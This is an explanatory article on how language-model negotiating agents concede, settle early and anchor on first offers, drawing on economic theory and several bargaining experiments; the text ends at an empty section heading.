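# Soft bargaining and premature agreement between language-model negotiators

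## What does it mean for an AI agent to bargain softly?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can act as negotiators. A person or company tells the model what to buy or sell and within what limits, and the model exchanges messages and offers with the other side until they reach a deal or one of them gives up. Walmart, for example, already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, 2026, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*). If the supplier also uses an agent, two models settle terms that bind both parties, though neither party takes part in the conversation.

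Evidence is mixed on the common worry that these agents concede too much or too soon. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models bargain with each other. One cautious model conceded heavily as a buyer, while the most successful model, as a seller, opened far above its cost and lowered its price in measured steps. To judge whether an agent bargained well, we need to know what it could have got, and economists have a few terms for this.

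### The parts of a bargain

The *principal* is the person or organisation an agent negotiates for, and the *counterpart* is the agent or person on the other side. Each principal has an *outside option*, which is what they get if they make no deal. This determines their *reservation price*, the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept.

If a seller will accept no less than $60 and a buyer will pay no more than $100, any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. This range is the *bargaining zone*, which many papers call the ZOPA ("zone of possible agreement"). A sale creates a *surplus* of $40, because something worth $60 to its owner passes to someone who values it at $100. The price determines how that $40 is divided. At $72 the buyer gains $28 and the seller $12, so the buyer's *surplus share* is 28/40, or 70%.

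Outside options change all of these numbers. If the buyer finds the same item elsewhere for $90, the buyer's limit falls to $90 and the surplus to $30. The same price of $72 then gives the buyer only 60% of it. If instead the seller has a rival bid of $105, no bargaining zone exists and the right result is no deal.

A *concession* is a change in one's own offer that makes it better for the counterpart. Its size in dollars means little by itself, so Bergemann and colleagues measure it as a share of the gap between a side's current offer and its limit. If the seller, whose limit is $60, comes down from $95 to $88, it gives up $7 of a $35 gap, a concession rate of 20%. The same $7 step down from $74 would be a rate of 50%.

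When price is the only issue, each dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. Every price in the zone is then *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no change can improve the deal for one side without making the other worse off. With several issues, some changes can benefit both sides. Suppose the buyer would pay $15 extra for delivery this week, and early delivery costs the seller $5. Including it raises the surplus from $40 to $50, and a slightly higher price lets both sides share the gain. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that draws on business-school exercises, therefore scores creating value (how large the total surplus becomes) separately from claiming it (what share each side takes). An agent that is soft only on price transfers money from its principal to the other side, but agents that split every issue down the middle can leave both principals with less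 than they could have had.

### How an experiment runs

Most of the evidence comes from simulated negotiations, and the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues is fairly typical. Each agent receives private instructions with its role, its reservation price, a description of the item and the formula for its score. The seller posts a listing price, the buyer replies, and they take turns for up to ten rounds. On each turn the agent writes reasoning that its counterpart never sees, then acts through a fixed set of commands: make an offer, accept or reject one, send a message, look up past market prices, or quit. Separating binding offers from chat matters because "$80" in free text could be an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. If they reach a deal, the buyer scores its reservation price minus the sale price, and the seller scores the sale price minus its reservation price.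 If they don't, both score zero.

The models were DeepSeek-V3-0324, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each played both roles against every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. In 200 of the listings, no price could suit both sides. The instructions contained expert advice, such as opening aggressively and pacing concessions, so the results may understate how soft the models would be without that advice.

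Other researchers change parts of this design. In PieArena, the agents exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds and then record the agreed terms in a structured form. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second model with a simulated counterpart whose limit, urgency and stance the tested agent has to infer. This addresses a weakness of contests between two models, where a good score may reflect either a strong agent or a weak opponent. However, the simulated counterpart follows preset rules, which a live one might not.

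### Soft bargaining and premature agreement

*Soft bargaining* means conceding more, or sooner, than the principal's interest requires. Teachers of negotiation have long warned people against much the same thing. O'Reilly's *Tough versus Soft Negotiators*, an extract from the textbook *The Mind and Heart of the Negotiator*, describes soft negotiators as conceding too often and too generously, and revealing their reservation price, because they want the other party to feel good. Tough negotiators make the opposite mistake, holding out to the very end and often rejecting offers inside the bargaining zone.

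A single deal rarely shows what the principal's interest required. The buyer who pays $72 gets 70% of the surplus but may still have been soft if the seller would have come down to $66 two messages later, while a buyer who pays $90 may have bargained well against a seller who would not move. Researchers therefore average over many negotiations and compare the results with a reference. Bergemann and colleagues compare each model with the others in the same seat; Liang and Xu use a theoretical equilibrium; Zhang and colleagues calculate the best possible policy against their simulator, which they call optimal for that simulator only. All of them treat the score as the principal's interest. But a real principal who expects to deal with the same supplier for years might sensibly tell an agent to give up some of the surplus, and an agent that obeyed would not be soft.

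Two agents can both be soft without any understanding between them, since each may give way for reasons of its own.

*Premature agreement* means accepting a deal when the principal could expect to do better if the agent refused it or kept negotiating. The clearest case is accepting a deal worse than the outside option. People make this mistake too. Cohen, Leonardelli and Thompson (2010), in *The agreement bias in negotiation*, found that adding one teammate made negotiators better at walking away when no bargaining zone existed. Their results supported both faulty judgement and a wish to be liked as explanations. The word "agreement" itself also seems to attract people. In the experiments of *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion* (2016), participants chose a disadvantageous option more often when it was labelled "Agreement" than when it was labelled "Option A".

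Soft bargaining is harder to spot when the agent accepts an offer that beats its outside option but falls short of what further talks would probably bring. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, in which the agent looks for the best moment to stop waiting. Suppose our buyer, whose limit is $100, has an offer of $80, which is worth $20. One more round would bring the price down to $72, worth $28, unless the seller walks away and leaves the buyer with nothing. Continuing is worth $28 times the chance that the seller stays, so the buyer should hold out only if that chance exceeds 20/28, or about 71%. If the chance is 90%, accepting now gives up about $5 in expectation. If it is 60%, holding out gives up about $3. Whether accepting $80 is premature therefore depends on how likely the seller is to stay, and any loss from delay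 strengthens the case for accepting.

Some agents make this comparison explicitly in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), a tournament that mixes hand-written rules, search methods and language models. These agents estimate what continuing is worth by starting from the average value of the counterpart's current offer and their own last offer. Unless someone gives it a formula, a language model has to form this kind of estimate from the conversation.

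The same arithmetic applies to an agent's whole record. When walking away is worth nothing, as in TERMS-Bench, the expected payoff is the chance of a deal multiplied by the average gain from a deal. An agent that closes 95% of feasible deals and gets 40% of the surplus in each captures 38% overall. One that closes 75% and gets 55% captures 41%, so it has bargained better even though it closes fewer deals. If its closing rate fell to 65%, it would capture only 36% and would have been too stubborn.

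### Warm agents and fair splits

An agent's tone is a poor guide to whether it is bargaining softly. The University of Rhode Island's *Don't Bargain Over Positions* (2004), a workshop handout based on the negotiation book *Getting to Yes*, recommends being "soft on the people, hard on the problem". *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) turns that advice into two separate scales: warmth, which is attention to the counterpart and the relationship, and dominance, which is how hard a negotiator presses its own side's interests. Experimenters can set an agent high on both. Such an agent might thank the seller, ask what makes the sale urgent, and still refuse to pay more than $72.

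*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of warmth so far, a competition in which entrants wrote instructions for agents that then met in 180,098 negotiations. All the agents ran on the same model, and GPT-4.5 rated how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. Warm agents earned fewer points per closed deal than cold ones, but they earned more across all negotiations because they closed more deals.

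The second comparison may partly reflect softness. But warm agents may also have closed low-value deals that colder agents lost, which would lower the warm agents' average. The researchers do not treat warmth as sufficient. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that agents also needed to advocate for their own interests.

Soft bargaining is also different from fair bargaining. An equal division of the $40 surplus means a price of $80, and John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution predicts an equal division when the two sides are in symmetrical positions. An agent that sees only its own limit cannot locate $80. It can compute the midpoint between two offers, but that depends on the offers and need not be $80. If the buyer bids $50, the midpoint is $70 when the seller asks $90 and $90 when the seller asks $130. A buyer's agent that has the seller down to $72 and then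 volunteers $80 for the sake of equality is bargaining softly, unless its principal asked for equality. Two firm agents can also end up at $80, so an even split does not prove that either agent was soft.

### Why a fast deal proves nothing

The standard account of bargaining over time is the alternating-offers model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Two players who know everything about each other take turns proposing how to divide a surplus, which is worth less to them with each round of delay. Suppose a dollar next round is worth 90 cents now to either player. A player who refuses an offer becomes the proposer next round, so the current proposer has to offer 90% of a proposer's share. If that share is *x*, then *x* + 0.9*x* = 1, and *x* is about 53%. In our example, a seller who moves first asks for about $81, and the buyer accepts at once because waiting would only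 shrink the surplus.

Patience affects how the surplus is split, but not how quickly the two sides agree. If a dollar next round is worth 95 cents to the seller and still 90 to the buyer, a seller who makes the first offer gets 69% of the surplus, at a price of nearly $88. Accepting immediately is still the buyer's best move, so a negotiator who quickly agrees to a poor share may be playing as well as possible.

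When reservation prices are private, both sides have a reason to wait. Incomplete information is a leading explanation for delay, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, because a bargainer may reject an acceptable offer in the hope that the other side will revise its beliefs and make a more generous one. A buyer who accepts $90 at once reveals a limit of at least $90, but by refusing, the same buyer looks more like someone whose limit is $75, and the seller may lower the price.

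Even then, early concession is not always a mistake. *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Cramton, 1992) constructs an equilibrium in which delay signals a strong position, and a bargainer who expects large gains concedes earlier because that bargainer loses more by waiting. The buyer with a limit of $100 should then concede before the buyer with a limit of $75.

Hidden limits also mean that even good bargainers must sometimes miss trades that would benefit both sides. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation, with possible valuations spread continuously over overlapping ranges. It proves that no bargaining procedure can realise every worthwhile trade if both sides act in their own interest, neither expects to lose by taking part and no outsider subsidises the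 deal. Roughly, each side gains by pretending to be less keen than it is, and the rewards needed to make both honest add up to more than the trade produces.

In their worked example, scaled here to dollars, each side's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $100. The two sides name prices simultaneously and trade at the average if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In equilibrium, the seller asks two-thirds of its limit plus $25, and the buyer bids two-thirds of its limit plus $8.33. Our seller, with a limit of $60, asks $65; our buyer, with a limit of $100, bids $75; and they trade at $70. A buyer with a limit of $80 would bid about $62, and the sale would fail even though it would have gained the pair $20. Trade happens only when the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure yields larger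 total gains on average. By their formula, about 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the smallest ones and make up only 16% of the possible gains. If a pair of agents closed every worthwhile deal under these conditions, at least one of them could have done better for its principal by bargaining differently.

Bargaining times are just as hard to interpret. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, with a buyer who had private information about demand. The models took 2.98 rounds on average to settle, compared with 1.25 under rational play, and under the experiment's discounting the delay destroyed 21–34% of the attainable surplus. Judging softness by speed would therefore have made rational players look softest. The strongest models were also slower than the weakest (3.25 rounds against 2.75) and captured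 more of the surplus before discounting (98.9% against 91.0%). In the tournament of Bergemann and colleagues, by contrast, a deal in round nine scores the same as one in round one. The only risk in waiting there is ending with no deal, so a quick acceptance is harder to defend.

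## Do language-model agents give ground too easily?

The length of a negotiation is a poor measure of whether an agent gives ground too easily, so researchers have looked at how much the agent concedes with each offer, when it concedes, and what it gets in return. By these measures, some models concede readily while others bargain hard. A model can also bargain weakly as a buyer but competently as a seller.

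### Generous offers in a trading game

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play the same game. It has three players and two, three or four colours of chip, and each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value, between 10 cents and $1, for a chip of each other colour. On each turn, one player offers chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two accept or decline simultaneously. If both accept, one is chosen at random to trade. Each player makes three proposals, and their score is the increase in the value of their chips.

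The 216 human players came from the online platform Prolific and received real money for their gains in one of their two games. The researchers then replayed all 144 human games with the May 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with a purpose-built "Bayesian" program. This program tracks the values the other players might hold, rules out those that their decisions contradict, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

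The results for the three-colour game show why a score for the whole group can mislead. The first column of figures gives each group's total gain as a share of the largest gain possible from redistributing chips without leaving any player worse off. The other two columns describe the accepted proposals.

| Players | Share of possible group gain | Proposer's average gain | Chips offered per chip requested |
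|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian program | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o's trades benefited the group as much as people's did, but its proposers gained only about a third as much from each accepted trade. The proposer's gain is stronger evidence than the ratio of chips given up to chips received, since a proposer can benefit by giving up two chips it barely values for one it values highly. GPT-4o's rejected proposals were also less ambitious than people's, and would have earned the proposer 35 cents on average, compared with $1.83.

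The group total doesn't show this because generosity only moves money between players. Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to Ana and 90 cents to Ben, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. If Ana gives Ben ten blue chips, the pair gains $7. If she asks for ten green chips in return, she gains $3 and Ben gains $4. If she asks for only five, she gains 50 cents and Ben gains $6.50, but the total is still $7. When all players are equally generous, each loses money when proposing and gains it when responding. Qian and colleagues never mixed people and models in one group, so we don't know how much GPT-4o would have lost to a less generous opponent.

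Bad arithmetic may also explain some of the generosity. The instructions told the models never to propose a trade that would lose them money, yet Gemini lost an average of 31 cents on its accepted proposals in the two-colour game. The human players' screens showed what a proposal would be worth before they sent it, but the models had to calculate this themselves when proposing. Having GPT-4o deliberate more, by drafting several proposals and then choosing among them in a separate step, raised its groups' share of the possible gain only from 62% to 64%.

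When the models gave way early, they also often committed chips to one trade that they later needed for a better one. The researchers call this "forced regret". They identify it in hindsight, so a regretted trade may still have been a reasonable choice at the time.

Two newer but smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, bargained timidly but did not share GPT-4o's generosity. About 90% of their offers swapped one chip for exactly one chip of another colour. These offers rarely lost money but rarely made much, so they left gains unclaimed, and the groups earned less than human groups did.

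### Where an agent starts and how fast it moves

In the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues, different models faced each other, so whatever one model conceded, its opponent gained. Among the five buyers, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest concession rate, 0.67, meaning it gave up about two-thirds of the remaining gap to its limit each round. It captured only 24.3% of the surplus in the deals it made, which in our example would mean paying about $90 for the item. It also closed the smallest share of possible deals, 86.4%. The buyer o3, which had the lowest concession rate (0.47), captured 47.2% of the surplus and closed 98.0% of possible deals.

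A seller could do well while conceding quickly. o3, which conceded slowly as a buyer, conceded faster than any other seller, at a rate of 0.55, after opening at 3.04 times its cost. The other four models opened at about twice theirs. o3 still captured 77.0% of the surplus and closed 95.6% of possible deals, the highest figures for any seller.

For example, if our seller with a $60 limit opens at 3.04 times that limit, it asks $182. Giving up 55% of the gap between its price and its limit takes it to $115, and doing so again takes it to about $85. A seller that opens at $120 and gives up only 43% of the gap each time, the rate of the slowest seller, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is at about $79 after two steps. A third step would bring both to about $71, so the high opening gets a better price only if the buyer accepts before then. A concession rate therefore means little without the agent's opening and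 final prices.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show the downside of holding firm. As a seller, it took 72.6% of the surplus in the deals it closed, but it also lost the most deals, closing only 91.7% of its negotiations. If we count failed negotiations as zero, it captured about 67% of the available surplus, compared with about 74% for o3.

The rate covers only valid deals, so Flash's 0.67 leaves out the 13.6% of feasible negotiations that it failed to close. Flash may have conceded quickly to some sellers and walked away too soon from others, and a single average cannot separate the two. Both problems were milder when Flash was the seller. It captured 57.6% of the surplus, almost the same as GPT-4.1, and closed 94.9% of feasible negotiations.

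In the tournament, fast concession was associated with poor results for buyers. Its 15,000 negotiations make each model's average fairly precise, but it included only five models, which differ in much more than their concessions. For instance, o3 does long private reasoning before it answers, which might improve its opening offers, its estimates of the other side's limit and its timing. An experiment would have to vary only concession speed to isolate its effect.

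Zhang and colleagues tested three simple rules against a simulated counterpart, each conceding a fixed share of the remaining gap with every offer. The rule that conceded 30% closed 99.9% of feasible deals, compared with 92.2% for the rule that conceded 1%. It also got a larger share of the surplus in the deals it closed, 39% against 30%. These results depend on the simulator, whose chance of accepting an offer varies with how quickly the agent has been conceding, and a different counterpart might reward slower concessions. Still, they show that conceding faster doesn't always mean bargaining worse.

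In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), a study of negotiating agents instructed to express particular emotions, the size of concessions and the rate of deals did not move in the same direction. Buyers playing happy closed the most deals but drew some of the smallest concessions from sellers.

### Do newer models hold out for more?

The models in the chip game and the tournament date from 2024 and 2025. Zhang and colleagues tested thirteen models, twelve of them leading systems from around spring 2026, in 1,800 simulated negotiations each. These twelve closed between 95% and 99.9% of feasible deals. Their surplus shares varied much more:

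| Model | Feasible deals closed | Share of available surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini (older, smaller) | 52.2% | 19% |

All twelve models beat the simple concession rules. On the $40 surplus in our example, the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Doubao would be worth about $7 to the principal. This counterpart would have yielded more to a better negotiator, so getting more than half of the surplus does not make an agent firm. The twelve models scored between 57% and 77% relative to the best policy the researchers could calculate for the simulator. GPT-4o-mini had a different problem, failing to close almost half of the feasible deals.

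Zhang and colleagues also sorted the models into bargaining styles by their average offers, how often they were the side that closed the deal, and what they earned. Some opened high and held, some opened high and then conceded, some stayed near the middle, and others mostly accepted or refused. No model changed style when the researchers changed the counterpart's behaviour. Doubao compromised quickly, while GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, opened high and got the largest share per completed deal, 72%. If softness is a stable trait of particular models, an average across language models won't describe any of them well.

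All thirteen models captured less of the surplus when the counterpart's messages gave honest clues to its mood and stance than in matched tests with uninformative messages, even though the extra information should have helped. The loss ranged from 1 to 6 percentage points, and for four of the models it was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to friendly messages that drew excessive concessions and pressing ones that provoked erratic play. The loss also shrank when the researchers replaced the abstract items with real products and price histories from Amazon, perhaps because a market price gave the agents a firmer reference point.

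### Steady and sudden concessions

An average concession rate doesn't show when the concessions were made. A house buyer who raises an offer by $2,000 on each of five turns concedes as much as one who holds for four turns and then adds $10,000, but the seller learns far more from the steady increases. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this difference. Their buyer and seller negotiate over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller will take no less than $225,000 and the buyer will pay no more than $235,000, so the bargaining zone is $10,000 wide.

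They fit an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

*y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *x* is the turn and *y* is the offer. The offers start level, move, and level off again. The number *a* sets how sharply they move, *b* is half the distance they cover, *c* sets when they move, and *d* is the centre of the curve. The researchers derive two measures from the curve. "Burstiness" is the top speed of concession, which they get by multiplying *a* and *b* after rescaling both. The Concession-Rigidity Index is 1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*), where *T* is the number of rounds and 1.32/|*a*| is the length of the stretch in which offers move fastest. The index is near 1 when the concessions come in one short burst and near 0 when they are spread over the entire negotiation.

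Shah and colleagues had four small OpenAI models each play 100 games against itself, and compared the results with records of people from an earlier experiment. On an index of how concentrated concessions were in a few turns, people scored 0.64 as buyers and 0.72 as sellers in the version with free conversation. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer, conceding steadily through nearly all of its five turns. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74 as a seller, slightly above the human figure, with its concessions concentrated in about one and a half turns.

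Shah and colleagues read the low score as over-compliance, but the prices suggest otherwise. GPT-4.1-mini's and GPT-4o-mini's games both ended at a median price of $225,000, the seller's minimum. The "over-compliant" GPT-4.1-mini buyer therefore took the whole surplus, and the "rigid" GPT-4o-mini seller got none of it. The index reflects the timing of concessions but not their size, so a seller that conceded everything in a single turn would score as very rigid. The researchers in one place describe the index as the share of turns on which an agent refuses to move, but their formula does not measure that.

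The better evidence of softness is that the sellers, with three of the four models, often revealed their minimum price early, against instructions, which textbooks warn soft negotiators not to do. People in the same position settled at $230,000, the middle of the bargaining zone. However, the buyers' instructions may have helped them. In the prompts that Shah and colleagues print for a later set of experiments, the buyer's "target price" is $225,000, which is also the seller's secret minimum, so a buyer that opens at that price and doesn't move is following its instructions.

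Those later experiments varied how urgently each side needed a deal and what alternatives it had. A good negotiator should ask for more when it can easily walk away, but pairs of GPT-4.1-mini agents reached the same median price whether the seller's position was strong or weak. When the instructions described the house and listed recent local sales, that price was $232,500, which gave the seller 75% of the surplus. Without those details, it was $225,000, which gave the seller none. With the details, most GPT-4.1-nano prices were $235,000, the buyer's maximum, so those buyers gave up the entire surplus.

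### The seat matters as well as the model

When a model negotiates against itself, one side gains from the other's concessions. Many models seem to do worse in one role than in the other, and the weaker role is not the same for all of them. General agreeableness might not produce this pattern, because a model that gave way in both roles could reach agreements near the middle.

In Liang and Xu's supply-contract negotiations, when the buyer and seller used the same model, buyers got on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. These differences partly persisted when models from different companies negotiated. As a seller against other companies' models, the strongest Qwen model got only 27% of the surplus, less than any other company's top model, even though it was highly capable by the study's other measures. Google's top model got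 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Among models from the same company, the more capable one usually did better. For example, against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9%, while a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%.

These shares measure how much each model concedes relative to its opponent. An even split is not the right benchmark in this game, so the shares don't establish that a Qwen seller or an OpenAI buyer is soft. But they do make it risky to test a model as a buyer and assume that it will sell in the same way.

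### Concessions that bring nothing back

All of these studies concern one price or one trade at a time. In a contract with many terms, conceding can be good bargaining if the agent gives up something it values little for something it values highly. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce, 2026) tested whether agents make such exchanges. Pairs of Qwen3-235B agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in allowance, model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories.

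For each trial, the researchers drew random weights for how much each side cared about each term. They scaled each agent's results so that 0 is the value of walking away and 1 is the value of its ideal contract. They ran 100 trials in each of four conditions. In one, neither agent knew the other's priorities. In the others, the buyer, the seller or both received a list that sorted the counterpart's wishes into critical, important and flexible. The list came with advice to use it as leverage and never to give the other side what it wanted without getting something in return.

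An agent that follows this advice should do better when it has the list. Knowing that the buyer badly wants a sedan, the seller can agree to a sedan and charge more for it. The results were different:

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
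| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069, more than three times the standard error, and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The seller's loss could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 0.026 if we treat the two sets of trials as independent.

The averages also cover only the trials that ended in a deal. If we score each failure as 0, the buyer's average barely changes when the seller gets the list (0.57 without it, 0.56 with it), while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. By this measure, the list hurt the seller without helping the buyer. But the rise in failed deals may be due to chance. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, the failure rate was 11% without the list and 10% with it. The buyer again gained 0.070, and the seller lost only 0.016. With both models, the seller's knowledge benefited the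 buyer and did not help the seller.

To find out why, the researchers first checked whether the agents had understood the information. They used a language model to read each agent's private reasoning and extract what it believed the other side wanted. Informed buyers' beliefs were more than 70% accurate by the middle of the negotiation. Before either side made an offer, one buyer noted that the seller cared little about the trade-in allowance and the down payment, so the buyer planned to push on those.

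They then compared each offer with the same agent's previous one and calculated how far it had moved towards what the agent believed its counterpart wanted, and how far it had moved, on average, towards the agent's own top priorities. Suppose a seller cuts the delivery time from 30 days to 10 because the buyer wants the car soon. If the same offer raises the price by $1,000, the seller is trading faster delivery for more money, but if the other terms stay the same, the seller is conceding it for nothing in return.

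When agents made a concession, their own gain on that turn was typically near zero or negative. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least back for its concessions. With Qwen, sellers moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers moved away from what they thought the seller wanted. With DeepSeek-R1, both sides accommodated each other. The finding that sellers accommodate buyers is therefore more dependable than the finding about buyers, because it appeared with both models.

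This test is strict because it counts a gain only if it appears in the same offer as the concession. People often concede and wait for the other side to return the favour on the next turn, which would count here as getting nothing. The final contracts suggest that Qwen's sellers, at least, rarely got that later return. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior did not get a better price for it. The average difference was under $1,000, and the final price followed the first price proposed much more closely than it followed either side's priorities.

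Parts of the design encouraged agents to give way. The instructions stressed the importance of making a deal, and the researchers set the value of walking away equal to that of the worst possible contract, so almost any agreement was better than none. A principal with a good alternative would want a firmer agent. But these conditions were the same whether or not the seller had the list, so they alone cannot explain why the extra information did not help.

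Cosentino and colleagues also tried a direct remedy. Before each offer, both agents had to name one thing to concede, one thing to demand in return, and the package that combined them. This brought the contracts no closer to Pareto-efficient deals. Among informed Qwen agents, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the seller's score rose only from 0.440 to 0.463, within the margin of error. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by adding accessories and demanding that the allowance go back to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade on its own, but the seller's undid the trade the buyer had just proposed.

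## Do first offers and even splits decide the price?

A seller who asks for more may get more for two reasons. One is anchoring, in which the asking price can shift the buyer's idea of what is reasonable and so lead it to bid higher. The other is that if the two sides settle halfway between their offers, a higher asking price raises the halfway point even if the buyer's bid doesn't change. Most studies measure only the combined effect, so we start with splitting the difference alone.

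### How an opening becomes a price

If agents settle exactly halfway between their opening offers, then

price = (seller's opening + buyer's opening) / 2

Our seller has a limit of $60 and our buyer has a limit of $100. If the seller opens at $120, the buyer opens at $70, and they split the difference, they settle at $95 and the buyer keeps only $5 of the $40 surplus. Each extra dollar on either opening raises the price by 50 cents, so a seller who opened at $150 would get $110. A buyer that still split the difference would lose its principal $10, and a buyer that respected its $100 limit would have to drop the rule or walk away.

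A high first offer hurts the buyer more when it also pulls up the buyer's bid, an effect called anchoring. Suppose the seller opens at $150 instead of $120, and the buyer bids $82 instead of $70. The halfway price rises from $95 to $116, or 70 cents for each extra dollar the seller asked. A buyer can also respond by bidding lower. A bid of $40 against $150 brings the halfway price back to $95.

Agents rarely split the difference in one step. If each new offer is the average of the last two, the offers run $120, $70, $95, $82.50, $88.75 and approach about $87. In general, they approach one-third of the first offer plus two-thirds of the second, so the side that responds has twice as much influence on the price as the side that opens. With openings of $150 and $70, they approach about $97, which our buyer could just about accept.

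### The middle of the offers and the middle of the zone

None of these prices is $80, the middle of the bargaining zone. To connect the two midpoints, call the distance between an agent's opening and its own limit its padding. Then

halfway price = middle of the zone + (seller's padding − buyer's padding) / 2

In the first example, the seller pads by $60 and the buyer by $30, which gives $80 + $15 = $95. Two agents that pad by the same amount will reach $80, the middle of the zone, even if neither can calculate that midpoint or favors fair deals. An average price near the middle is therefore weak evidence that models prefer equal deals.

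Theory gives the $80 price some support. The Nash bargaining solution is the price that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. At $80 the product is 20 × 20 = 400, and at $95 it is 5 × 35 = 175. The product is largest at an equal split if an extra dollar is always worth the same to both sides and neither has another bargaining advantage. A buyer who is more risk-averse than the seller gets less than half. If the buyer can get the item elsewhere for $90, the Nash price falls to $75.

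Nash's solution also assumes that both sides know both limits. When limits are hidden, *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of honesty between bargaining agents, substitutes the middle of the range that a party believes possible. It uses the result as a descriptive baseline, not as a prediction of rational play. The game's rules set the price at the midpoint of the bid and the ask whenever the bid is high enough, so a midpoint price doesn't show whether models like to split the difference.

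### GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra

The claim that language models anchor on first offers and split the difference comes largely from *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a set of bargaining games called NegotiationArena. In 100 games, GPT-4 played both the seller, whose cost was between 20 and 40, and the buyer, whose limit was between 60 and 80. The seller always made the first offer. The rank correlation between the opening and final prices was 0.72, where 1 would mean that ranking the games by either price gives the same order. Each new offer also tended to be close to the average of the previous two.

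Both results are weaker than they look. A seller with a cost of 38 has good reason to open and settle higher than a seller with a cost of 22, so the opening and final prices would be correlated even if the opening had no influence on the buyer. Each new offer will also normally fall between the last two, because each side is moving towards the other. Even an agent that gives up only a fifth of the gap each time would make offers that rise and fall with the average of the last two offers.

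Bianchi and colleagues found better evidence of a splitting habit when they gave some buyers a limit about ten times the seller's cost. Such a buyer should accept the asking price or bid below it, but GPT-4 bid above it in 41% of games, compared with 11% for ordinary buyers. Telling the buyer to be self-interested made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 thought it had to meet the seller in the middle to negotiate successfully.

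Even so, GPT-4 did not divide the surplus equally. In the same researchers' tournament, the seller's cost was 40 and the buyer's limit was 60, so an even split meant a price of 50. Most pairs of models traded below that. As a buyer, GPT-4 paid 41 on average, leaving its opponents about 5% of the surplus.

In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) reported prices much closer to the middle. They had Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain with itself ten times for each of 100 combinations of limits between $1,000 and $1,900. Both agents were told to be strategic, aggressive and patient, and neither knew the other's limit. When a worthwhile deal was possible, prices were on average within 8.7% of the surplus from the midpoint of the zone, or about $3.50 in our example. The researchers took this as a sign that neither side could exploit the other.

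The printed conversations look less balanced. In two of them, the seller's limit was $1,000, the buyer's was $1,100, and the seller opened at $2,000. One ended at $1,100, which gave the seller the whole $100 between the limits, and the other ended at $1,000, which gave it all to the buyer. The average of the two prices is exactly midway between the limits. Splitting the difference between the opening offers would have produced prices far above the buyer's limit, so the limits seem to have mostly determined the prices here.

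The agents settled further from an even split when Deng and colleagues told both of them both limits, even though they could then have worked out where it was. For the larger surpluses, the seller, who moved first, got 63% of the surplus when the agents were told to be patient and 78% when they were told to close quickly. The Rubinstein model predicts this kind of advantage for the first mover when both sides are impatient. The advantage is hard to reconcile with a general preference for equality.

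### What newer models do

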